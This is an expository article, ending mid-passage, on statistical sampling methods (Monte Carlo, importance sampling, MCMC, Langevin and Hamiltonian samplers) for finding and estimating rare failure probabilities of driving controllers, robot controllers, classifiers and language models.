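# Sampling methods for finding the failures of learned systems and estimating how often they occur

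## What is being sampled, and why is random testing not enough?

Rare-event sampling is a family of computational methods for finding a system's rare outcomes and estimating how often they occur. For a learned system, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, the outcomes of interest are failures, such as a driving policy steering into another car or a language model giving a stranger instructions for making a poison. A good system may fail once in a million uses. Someone who tries it a few thousand times under ordinary conditions will almost certainly see no failures, and won't be able to tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

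These sampling methods are much older than the learned systems they are now used to test. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the first of them in 1951, for estimating how many particles get through a barrier, and cited an unpublished report by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Computational physicists and chemists later used the idea to study molecular events that would otherwise almost never occur in a simulation, such as two proteins binding. Reliability engineers had a similar problem with structures and machines, for which simulations can be slow. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, mention aerospace and nuclear models that need up to several days of computing for a single evaluation. Researchers have recently applied these methods quite directly to language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language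 Models* (2026) adapts estimation methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a technique that chemists developed for simulating proteins.

### The parts of the problem

The *system under test* is the model or controller under examination, together with its simulator if it has one. Write $x$ for everything random in one run. The *input distribution*, with density $f(x)$, is the tester's assumption about the conditions, disturbances or prompts that the system will meet. A *score* $s(x)$ measures how close the run came to failure, and the run counts as a failure when the score reaches a *threshold* $\gamma$. The *failure probability* is then

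$$p = \Pr[s(X) \ge \gamma] = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge \gamma\}\, f(x)\, dx,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The *failure distribution* is the input distribution restricted to failures and rescaled so that it sums to one:

$$f(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{f(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge \gamma\}}{p}.$$

The rescaling leaves the relative odds alone. If one failure was twice as likely as another to begin with, it still is.

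A driving example makes these symbols concrete. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second car arrives from one of the four branches. The first car detects the second only through a noisy sensor. The sensor takes 23 readings per run, each with four numbers for relative position and velocity, and the simulator adds normally distributed noise to every number, so the noise in one run is a list of 92 numbers. The starting positions, speeds and routes also vary at random. The score is the smallest distance between the two cars during the run, and a distance of zero is a collision. Smaller distances are more dangerous, so the formula above needs minus the distance as the score. The first car's controller chooses its speed by a fixed rule, the Intelligent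 Driver Model, and is not learned. But the paper treats it as a black box, running it without using any knowledge of how it works, so a trained policy could replace it without changing the definitions.

As a baseline for their own method, they first ran *naive Monte Carlo*, which draws runs at random from the input distribution and counts the failures. This took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster.

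| Second car arrives from | Runs | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ |

These probabilities describe the simulation and, like any failure probability, depend on the input distribution someone specified. Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to get a reasonable failure rate, and a different level would have given different numbers.

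A *failure mode* is a group of similar failures, which appears as a separate region of high density in the failure distribution. In the table, collisions with a car from the north and collisions with a car from the south are natural candidates. If the second car came from each branch equally often, about 87 per cent of all collisions would involve a car from the north and only about one in 600 a car from the south, so a sample of a few hundred failures could easily contain no southern collisions. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried to train a single generative model to produce failures for all four branches. Northern collisions quickly dominated the training data and the model overlooked the other modes, so they trained one model per branch instead.

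With a language model, randomness can come from the prompt or from how the model chooses its tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) draw only the prompt at random. The model assigns every possible token a number, called its logit, and always outputs the token with the highest logit. A failure occurs when that token is a particular target token, so a natural score is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, with a threshold of zero.

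In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. Chat models normally pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same harmful question can get thousands of refusals and one useful answer. This randomness corresponds to the sensor noise in the car example. A *judge*, a classifier that decides whether an output counts as a failure, scores the answers. It grades each one for harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they set the failure threshold at 0.75. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training. The model's single top-ranked answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0 per cent of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

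That second figure should be treated with some caution, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, add one false failure to every question. The judge is effectively part of the definition of failure, and its mistakes matter more when failures are rarer.

Neither example has a known exact answer to test a method against, so it is useful to have a third that does. Let a single disturbance $X$, perhaps a side wind measured in standard deviations, follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is $X$ itself and the threshold is 4. Then

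$$p = \Pr[X > 4] = 3.17 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about one run in 31,600. The failure distribution is the sliver of the bell curve beyond 4, magnified by a factor of 31,600. It hugs the threshold: the average failure lies at 4.23, and fewer than one failure in a hundred lies beyond 5. There is one failure mode. If the system also failed below −4, there would be two, with a wide stretch of safe values between them, and the failure probability would double to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵.

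### Proving, finding and measuring

The term "safety testing" covers three different tasks. *Verification* means proving that no failure exists, *falsification* means finding one example of a failure, and *estimation* means working out how often failures occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) adds a fourth task between falsification and estimation, which is finding the most likely failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also separates the sampling methods used for falsification and estimation from formal methods.

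A proof is the strongest of the three results, when it is possible. It needs a mathematical model of the system and has to cover every possible course of events, which is why formal verification often has difficulty with large problems, as Corso and colleagues explain. Another obstacle would remain even with more computing power. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so some absurdly large sensor error will probably make any car crash. In the side-wind example, a proof of safety is impossible because the system does fail, so we need to know whether it fails often enough to matter.

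Falsification is easier and very useful. For language models it is called red teaming, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes as a search for inputs that elicit failures. One counterexample refutes a claim of perfect safety, and an engineer can often fix the problem it exposes. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

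The worst failure is a poor measure of risk because it may be extremely unlikely. In the side-wind example, a search for the highest score might return a wind of 10, which is a failure. But the input distribution gives a wind of 10 less than a billionth of a billionth of the density it gives a wind of 4, and practically all real failures would happen near 4.

Finding the most likely failure is better, but it still doesn't give the probability of failure. The original system fails whenever the wind exceeds 4. Suppose a second system fails only when the wind is between 4 and 4.01. Both have the same most likely failure, a wind of 4, with the same density, but the second system fails about 24 times less often. The probability of failure depends on how much of the input distribution the failures cover, so it can't be determined from a single point.

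Estimation, on the other hand, can also produce the other two kinds of result. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method that maps the failure distribution finds failures in the process and can identify the most likely of them. This holds as long as the method reaches failures. If a sampler reaches none and estimates a probability of zero, it provides no examples and little information about how often failures occur.

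### What naive Monte Carlo costs

Suppose that a tester makes $N$ independent runs and $K$ of them fail. The natural estimate is $\hat{p} = K/N$. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p$, and a single toss has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $N$ independent tosses divides the variance by $N$, so the standard error of $\hat{p}$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a rare event the size of the error relative to $p$ is what counts, because an error of 0.0001 is tiny beside a probability of one half and enormous beside one in a million. Dividing by $p$ gives

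$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

The product $pN$ is the expected number of failures in the test, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10 per cent takes about a hundred failures, which means about $10^8$ runs at $p = 10^{-6}$. Monteiro and colleagues give the general rule that a probability near $10^{-r}$ needs $10^{r+2}$ samples for an error of 10 per cent. The side-wind example needs about 3.2 million runs. The thousand or so southern collisions in the table above correspond to an error of about 3 per cent, and finding them took 707 million simulations.

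With far fewer runs than this, the estimate becomes nearly useless. Ten thousand runs of the side-wind system will produce no failures 73 per cent of the time, giving an estimate of zero. A single failure gives an estimate of $10^{-4}$, about three times too high, and more failures push it higher still. Wu and Hilton point out that when $p$ is well below $1/N$ the average is almost always 0, so a tester can't tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. They made $2^{32}$ runs, about 4.3 billion, to establish reference values for the probabilities of tokens as rare as $10^{-9}$. Even that many runs should produce only about four hits for the rarest of these tokens, so the reference value itself has an error of nearly 50 per cent.

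Testing that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-pN}$. This drops to 5 per cent when $pN$ is about 3, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. So after $N$ runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below $3/N$. Three million runs without a failure give an upper limit of $10^{-6}$ but no lower limit, so the true value might be $10^{-7}$ or zero.

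Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on how often people use the system. The expected number of failures in $n$ uses is $np$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. At $p = 10^{-6}$, a test with 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of showing a failure, but a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand failures daily.

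The expected number of failures differs from the chance of at least one failure, which for independent uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 per cent, because some days have more than one. They use the approximation $1-(1-p)^n \approx np$ in passing, but it holds only when $np$ is well below 1. When queries differ in risk, Jones and colleagues multiply the chances that each query is safe and subtract the product from 1, which gives $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$.

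This arithmetic assumes that inputs will follow the same distribution in use as in testing. People who attack language models do not sample their prompts from that distribution. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about failures with negligible estimated probability, because a change in the inputs, especially a deliberate one, can make a very rare input common.

### Drawing from another distribution

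Naive Monte Carlo wastes nearly all of its effort on runs that go well. *Importance sampling* draws from another distribution, the *proposal*, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let the proposal have density $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral for $p$ changes nothing:

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge \gamma\}\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(X) \ge \gamma\}\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

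The last expression is an average over draws from $q$. The ratio $w(x)$, called the *importance weight*, is the original probability of a draw divided by its probability under the proposal. A failure that the proposal makes a thousand times more common gets a weight of one thousandth. To estimate $p$, one draws $N$ times from $q$, adds up the weights of the draws that fail, and divides by $N$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that $f$ does.

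In the side-wind example, an obvious proposal is a bell curve of the same width centred on the threshold of 4, so that half of its draws are failures. The weight is $w(x) = e^{8-4x}$, so a draw at 4 counts for 0.000335 and a draw at 5 for 0.000006. The relative error is about $2.1/\sqrt{N}$, so 10 per cent precision takes about 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for naive Monte Carlo.

Unequal weights have a price, though. If a few draws carry most of the total, the rest contribute next to nothing. The *effective sample size* puts a number on this. It is the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones, and the usual formula, applied here to the draws that failed, is

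$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the others. Of 1,000 draws from the proposal centred on 4, about 500 are failures, and these are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted ones.

Moving the proposal further out produces more failures but can make the estimate far worse. With the centre at 8, practically every draw fails, but most real failures lie just above 4, which is four standard deviations below the centre. A typical batch of 1,000 draws contains nothing below about 4.8, so the estimate will usually come out near $2 \times 10^{-6}$, more than ten times too low. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a very rare batch includes a draw near 4 with a huge weight, and reaching 10 per cent precision would take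 about 1.1 million runs. The tester may notice the problem from the effective sample size, which is between one and two for a typical batch.

The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself, as Angell and colleagues note for language models. Every draw from it is a failure with weight $p$, so a single draw would give $p$ exactly. But its formula contains $p$, the number we want to find. The methods for rare failures differ mainly in how they avoid needing $p$. Markov chains, which are random walks through the space of inputs, can draw from the failure distribution without knowing it. Multilevel splitting approaches the failures through a series of lower thresholds, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts this method to language models.

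## How does Markov chain Monte Carlo find failures without gradients?

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) draws samples by a random walk. At each step, the sampler proposes a random change to its current input, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to a density fixed in advance, the *target density*. Nicholas Metropolis, Arianna and Marshall Rosenbluth, and Augusta and Edward Teller published the simplest such rule in 1953, for physical simulations of interacting particles. The version described here, *random-walk Metropolis*, doesn't need gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the score.

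### One step of the chain

Let $\pi(x)$ be the target density and suppose the chain is at $x$. One step goes as follows.

1. Add a random amount to $x$ to get a proposal $x'$. The random amount comes from a symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Run the system under test on $x'$ and use its score to compute $\pi(x')$.
3. Divide to get the acceptance ratio, $r = \pi(x')/\pi(x)$.
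4. If $r$ is 1 or more, move to $x'$. Otherwise move there with probability $r$ and stay at $x$ with probability $1-r$.
5. Record the chain's position as the next sample. If the chain stayed at $x$, then $x$ goes into the sample again.

The repeats are necessary because they give high-density points more weight. If the proposals are asymmetric, for instance because the inputs have hard limits, the sampler multiplies $r$ by the probability of proposing the reverse move and divides it by the probability of proposing the forward move.

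This procedure uses the target only in a ratio, so any constant factor cancels. For the failure distribution that constant is $1/p$, so we can run the chain without knowing $p$.

The system can also stay a black box, because the sampler needs only its score, in step 2, and the tester supplies the formula for the input density $f$. Since $x$ includes everything random in the run, the same $x$ always produces the same score. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) gives the example of collision-avoidance software on an aircraft. The software may combine program logic, models and data in complicated ways, but the smallest distance between any two aircraft during the simulation is enough to guide a chain.

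### Giving the chain a slope to climb

Using the failure distribution itself as the chain's target usually doesn't work. In the side-wind example, the threshold is 4, so the failure distribution is zero everywhere below 4. If the chain starts in calm air, at 0, and takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.5, the acceptance ratio for almost every proposal is zero divided by zero. If the program rejects these proposals, the chain stays at 0 until a single step carries it past 4, and each step has less than a one in a million billion chance of doing so. If the program accepts them, the chain wanders at random among the safe winds, with no safe wind more likely to be accepted than another. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for image classifiers in *Bayes-TrEx*, and note that gradient-based samplers have it too, since a density that is zero all around has no slope.

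A chain that starts at a failure can use the failure distribution as its target. Lipkis and Agogino reject every proposal that is not a failure and accept the others according to the ratio of their input density to that of the chain's current point. They get the first failure from a learned policy. But if the side-wind system also failed below −4, a chain that started at 4.2 would never cross the safe stretch in between.

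The usual remedy is a target that is small but positive for safe inputs and grows as they get closer to failure. For the side wind, one such target is

$$\pi(x) \propto f(x)\, e^{-5\max(0,\,4-x)}.$$

There is no penalty when the wind is above 4, but each unit below 4 divides the density by $e^5$, or about 148.

Suppose the chain is at 2 and proposes 2.5. The move multiplies the bell curve's height by $e^{-1.125}$, but it also eases the penalty from $e^{-10}$ to $e^{-7.5}$, a factor of $e^{2.5}$. The ratio is their product, $e^{1.375}$, or about 3.96, so the chain accepts. The reverse move has a ratio of $e^{-1.375}$, so the chain accepts it only about 25 per cent of the time. The chain therefore drifts towards failure, even though both runs were safe. It typically reaches its first failure within a few dozen runs when started from calm air. Once it has settled, about 27 per cent of its samples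 are failures, compared with 0.003 per cent of draws from the input distribution.

It may not be obvious that the rule produces the right proportions. Imagine a very large sample that already has them, with 396 points near 2.5 for every 100 near 2, and let every point propose a move to the other place. All 100 of the lower points move up. About a quarter of the 396 upper points move down, which is also 100. The flows cancel and the proportions stay as they are. The general form of this argument is *detailed balance*:

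$$\pi(x)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)}\right) = \min\big(\pi(x),\pi(x')\big) = \pi(x')\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(x')}\right).$$

Swapping the two points leaves the middle expression unchanged, so under the target distribution the chain moves between them equally often in each direction. A chain that has reached the target distribution therefore stays there. To reach it from a different starting distribution, the chain must also be able to get to every region that has nonzero probability. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) give these two conditions for a sound sampler, but warn that a sound sampler may still be slow when failure modes are far apart.

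The early samples reflect the starting point more than the target. In the side-wind target, a wind of 0 has a density about 160,000 times lower than a wind of 4, so a chain that starts at 0 should almost never return there. Users normally throw away these early samples, known as the *burn-in*. Each later sample is close to the one before, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws from the target.

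The step size affects how quickly the chain explores this target, which has a standard deviation of about half a unit. With steps of 0.01, the chain would accept nearly every proposal but need thousands of them to cross that distance. With steps of 10, it would reject nearly all of them. *Mixing* is how quickly a chain moves through all the regions that carry probability.

### Which targets give the right failures?

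The penalty rate of 5 was a choice, and other rates give very different results. With a rate of 1, the side-wind target peaks at a wind of 1 and only 0.1 per cent of samples are failures. With a rate of 50, 92 per cent are. But a high rate makes it hard for a chain to move between two failure modes. Suppose the system also fails below −4, and the penalty depends on the distance to the nearer threshold. With a rate of 5, the target density in calm air is 160,000 times lower than at either threshold, so a chain will hardly ever cross between them. With a rate of 2, the density in calm air is the same as at the thresholds, so the chain crosses easily, but only 1.3 per cent of its samples are failures. One compromise is *tempering*, which starts from a density that is easy to sample and moves gradually to the target, here by raising the rate from zero.

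*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) uses an exponential penalty of this kind, with tempering, to sample failures of robots and power grids. Its formula has no separate rate, so the units of the score determine how steep the penalty is. It also replaces the sharp corner at the threshold with a smooth curve, which lets the density keep rising inside the failure region by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7.

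A normal density can do the same job as the exponential. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, multiply the input density by a normal density in the distance to failure, which is zero for every failure. They found that variances between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well on their problems. In the side-wind example, a variance of 0.01 would make 57 per cent of samples failures, and a variance of 0.1 would make 15 per cent failures. Choosing the variance involves the same compromise as choosing the penalty rate. Delecki and colleagues also run several chains from different starting points in case a single chain stays in one failure mode.

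These penalties are all constant inside the failure region, apart from the smoothed corner in *RADIUM*, so the target there is proportional to the input density. If the safe samples are discarded, the rest follow the failure distribution exactly once the chain has run long enough. The penalty rate changes how many failures the chain collects, but not how likely those failures are relative to each other.

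Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, had a broader aim. RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) looks for situations in which a robot controller shows some behaviour that the user specifies, such as jerky motion or passing close to obstacles. Let $b(x)$ measure the behaviour. In *matching mode* the user names a value $b^*$, and the target is

$$\pi(x) \propto f(x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b(x)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

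This is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ around the desired value, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short. In *maximal mode* the user wants as much of the behaviour as possible, so there is no finite value to match. RoCUS therefore subtracts the average of $b$ and divides by its standard deviation to get $b_0$, maps $b_0$ to a value between 0 and 1 with $\beta = 1/(1+e^{-b_0})$, and matches $\beta$ to 1.

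The right $\sigma$ depends on the units of $b$, so RoCUS asks the user for a more intuitive number, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the approximate "volume" of the samples, meaning the share of the input distribution that they represent. In matching mode, RoCUS finds the $\sigma$ for which

$$\Pr\big[\,|b(X)-b^*| \le \sqrt{3}\,\sigma\,\big] = \alpha,$$

and in maximal mode the $\sigma$ for which $\Pr[\beta \ge 1-\sqrt{3}\,\sigma] = \alpha$. The $\sqrt{3}$ is there because a flat window that reaches $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ to either side has standard deviation $\sigma$, just like the bell curve. With the window in place of the bell curve, sampling would amount to drawing inputs at random and keeping the share $\alpha$ that landed inside it. Changing the behaviour from metres to centimetres multiplies $\sigma$ by 100 and leaves the samples alone.

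This method requires the distribution of $b$, which Zhou and colleagues estimate from random runs. The estimate takes few runs when $\alpha$ is 1 per cent, but when $\alpha$ is one in a million it takes about as many as the naive Monte Carlo test that the chain was supposed to replace.

Dawson and Fan use a simpler target, the input density times $e^{\text{cost}}$, where the cost measures how badly the run went. This factor has no threshold and keeps rising with severity. They want failures that are both likely and severe because they then repair the design against those failures.

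The side-wind example shows how far each target departs from the failure distribution. In this example, $b$ and the cost are based on the wind itself. Setting $\alpha$ to the true failure probability makes $\sigma$ about 0.01 in maximal mode.

| Target density | Samples that are failures | Average failure | Failures beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure distribution | 100% | 4.23 | 0.9% |
| Exponential penalty, rate 5 | 27% | 4.23 | 0.9% |
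| One-sided bell curve, variance 0.01 | 57% | 4.23 | 0.9% |
| Matching a score of 4, variance 0.01 | 35% | 4.07 | practically none |
| RoCUS maximal mode, α = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 42% | 4.30 | 2% |
| Rising with severity, factor $e^{5x}$ | 84% | 5.29 | 59% |

Maximal mode, whose target keeps rising, has the highest share of failures of any of the substitutes, but these failures misrepresent the risk because more than half lie beyond 5, where real failures are very rare. Matching mode instead collects borderline cases. As $\sigma$ shrinks, matching mode converges on inputs that score exactly 4, while maximal mode produces ever more extreme ones. Of these substitutes, only the two one-sided penalties approximate the failure distribution, and they get closer to it as the rate rises or the variance shrinks.

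### Why the chain does not give the failure probability

A chain can produce many failures without revealing how common they are, because the cancellation that made $p$ unnecessary also removed it from the output. If the target is the failure distribution, every sample is a failure, whether $p$ is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

Samples from a softened target give some information about $p$, but not enough to estimate it. The share of samples that fail is $p/Z$, where $Z$ is the *normalising constant*, the total area under $f(x)\,e^{-5\max(0,4-x)}$. In the side-wind example, 26.5 per cent of the samples fail and $Z$ is $1.19 \times 10^{-4}$, which gives the correct answer of $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ for $p$. But in a real problem $Z$ is as unknown as $p$, and the chain runs without computing it.

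The average of $e^{5\max(0,4-x)}$, which undoes the penalty, is exactly $1/Z$ over the target, but a chain of any reasonable length will estimate it badly. Half of this average comes from winds below zero, which the chain visits about once in 750,000 samples, so it will miss them. Lipkis and Agogino instead run chains on a family of targets between the input distribution and the failure distribution, and add up the changes from one to the next. Bridge sampling, a related method, estimates the ratio of normalising constants between neighbouring targets.

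### What the samples showed about classifiers and robots

RoCUS grew out of Bayes-TrEx, which Booth and colleagues built to find inputs that an image classifier labels with a chosen level of confidence. One test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They could not differentiate the program that draws the scenes, so they used random-walk Metropolis, which proposes small random changes to the objects' positions, colours and other properties. To guarantee that the samples were false detections of a cube, they removed cubes from the input distribution and searched for scenes in which the classifier still detected one with near-certain confidence.

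The method did find such scenes. In one, containing only cylinders and cubes, the classifier was 97.1 per cent confident that there was a sphere. Removing a small red cylinder lowered its confidence to 0.1 per cent. The classifier never wrongly and confidently reported two cylinders in the 15,000 test images, but the sampler generated scenes in which it did. This is fairly good evidence that sampling can expose mistakes that don't show up on a fixed test set. Each sample took 3.75 seconds, so Booth and colleagues stopped each search after 500. They had no firm test of whether the chain had run long enough.

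Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to robots on two tasks. In the first, a point-sized robot crosses an arena from the lower left corner to the upper right. Fifteen random obstacle points, or 30 coordinates, make up the input. In the second, an arm with seven joints reaches for a random spot underneath a divider on a table, and the input is the position of that spot. They tested these controllers:

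- a planner that grows a tree of random points until it reaches the goal, on both tasks
- a *dynamical system*, a formula that steers straight for the goal and bends the motion around obstacles, on both tasks
- a neural network trained to imitate smoothed paths from the tree planner, on the arena task
- a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, on the arm task

The tree planner makes random choices, so its list of random points became part of the input. Each run of the sampler drew 10,000 samples, discarded the first 5,000 as burn-in, and took one to three hours on an ordinary computer.

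In the arena, they looked for obstacle layouts that let the robot travel in nearly a straight line. The average deviation fell from 0.256 over random layouts to 0.084 over the sampled ones for the dynamical system, and from 0.470 to 0.162 for the tree planner. Both controllers did best in a diagonal corridor between obstacles. The dynamical system's layouts also tended to have obstacles at both ends of the corridor, because its formula keeps deflecting the robot after it passes an obstacle, and obstacles at the ends help keep it on course.

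The imitation network's deviation fell only from 0.378 to 0.301, which may mean that it rarely travels straight or that the chain missed the layouts where it does. The samples also showed that the network mostly went round obstacles to the left, which the average deviation did not reveal. Many independent restarts gave the same result, and the network's design does not favour either side, so Zhou and colleagues attribute this bias to chance in the training data or training process. The network also passed very close to obstacles, like the smoothed paths it had learned from.

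The most practical result was a fix for the dynamical system that controlled the arm. The system succeeded on fewer than 15 per cent of targets, although the same formula always succeeded when it moved only the hand, without the rest of the arm. Zhou and colleagues sampled the targets where the hand ended up closest to its goal, and every success was on the left side of the divider. The proposals could jump between the sides, so the chain was probably not just stuck in one region. The arm did worse on the right because its joints made the forearm or elbow more likely to catch on the edge of the divider there, even when the hand was clear of it. After the researchers increased the clearance around the edge from 10 to 20 centimetres, the controller reached targets on both sides.

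Looking at samples led to a real repair here, but this example gives little evidence about rare failures. The controller failed most of the time, so the chain was used to find successes. A thousand random targets would probably have produced a hundred or so successes, enough to show the same pattern. The controller was also a hand-written formula, not a learned one. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with the simple alternative of running many random situations and keeping the most extreme. They object that this wastes the other runs and that strict selection yields examples that are too similar. Both objections are sensible, and they matter more when the behaviour is rarer.

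The robot tasks also had few inputs, with 30 numbers in the arena (not counting the tree planner's own random points) and three for the arm. Delecki and colleagues say that random walks work less well as the number of dimensions grows, and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives this as a reason to train a generative model instead. The difficulty arises even when the target is just a standard normal distribution, with no failures to find. Suppose that a step typically changes each input by half a standard deviation. With one input, the chain accepts about 84 per cent of its proposals. With 92 inputs, the number of sensor errors in the intersection example, it accepts about 2 per cent, because a random step in so many directions almost always leads somewhere less likely. Halving the step size raises acceptance to about 23 per cent,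 but the random walk then needs four times as many steps to cover the same distance.

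## What do gradients add to the search?

Random-walk Metropolis proposes steps in all directions equally often. The gradient of the log target density, $\nabla \log \pi(x)$, lists the slope along each input and points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A sampler can use it to propose better steps, but the tester then has to differentiate the score, which many simulators don't allow.

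### Steps that lean uphill

The *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA) makes one change to the random walk. It shifts the current point along the gradient before adding the noise:

$$x' = x + \tau\,\nabla\log\pi(x) + \sqrt{2\tau}\,\eta,$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $\eta$ is standard normal noise. For the side-wind target with penalty rate 5, the gradient below the threshold is $5-x$, so at a wind of 2 it is 3. A step size of 0.1 shifts the centre of the proposal to 2.3, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45.

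The shift makes upward moves easier to propose than downward ones, so the acceptance ratio has to correct for it:

$$r = \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}, \qquad q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x - \tau\nabla\log\pi(x)\rVert^2}{4\tau}\right).$$

Suppose the chain is at 2 and proposes a move to 2.5. The target density is 3.96 times higher there, but the chain is also 3.69 times more likely to propose this move than the reverse one, because the gradient at 2.5 would centre the return proposal on 2.75. The acceptance ratio is 3.96/3.69, or 1.07, so the chain accepts the move. It would accept the reverse move 93 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the random walk. Most of the preference for failures now comes from the proposals, so the chain wastes fewer runs on rejected moves.

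The correction also keeps the chain's target right even if the shift uses a completely wrong gradient, as long as $r$ uses the same formula in both directions. A bad gradient slows the chain down but doesn't bias it in the long run.

Gradients help modestly with a single input. Starting from calm air, MALA reaches its first failure in roughly half as many runs as the random walk, which saves no computation if calculating the gradient doubles the work per run. The gain is much larger with many inputs. On the earlier standard normal target with 92 inputs, with noise of half a standard deviation per input, the random walk accepted about 2 per cent of its proposals, while MALA accepts about 88 per cent. MALA accepts more because the gradient almost exactly offsets the noise's tendency to move the point away from the centre.

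### Longer moves with momentum

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) uses the gradient along a whole path. It treats the current input as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is $-\log\pi(x)$, so likely inputs lie in the valleys.

1. Draw a random momentum $v$ from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the ball's motion in small increments, using the gradient to update the momentum and the momentum to update the position.
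3. Compute the total energy, $H = -\log\pi(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$, at both ends of the path.
4. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$.

The final accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulated motion. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the chain would accept every end point. In the side-wind example, a ball that starts at 2 with no momentum passes the threshold of 4 after 1.23 units of time and rolls on to 4.9 before turning back. If the path lasts 1.5 units, it ends at 4.6, so one step takes the chain from a fairly ordinary wind to a failure. But with increments of 0.1, that step needs about 15 gradients. A path with a single increment is the same as a MALA step.

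The path length is hard to choose because a long path can double back to where it began. The No-U-Turn Sampler, a common version of HMC, stops the path when it starts to turn back.

*Second-order Langevin dynamics*, also called underdamped, keeps the momentum but changes it gradually, through friction and noise:

$$dx = v\,dt, \qquad dv = \nabla\log\pi(x)\,dt - \gamma v\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,dB.$$

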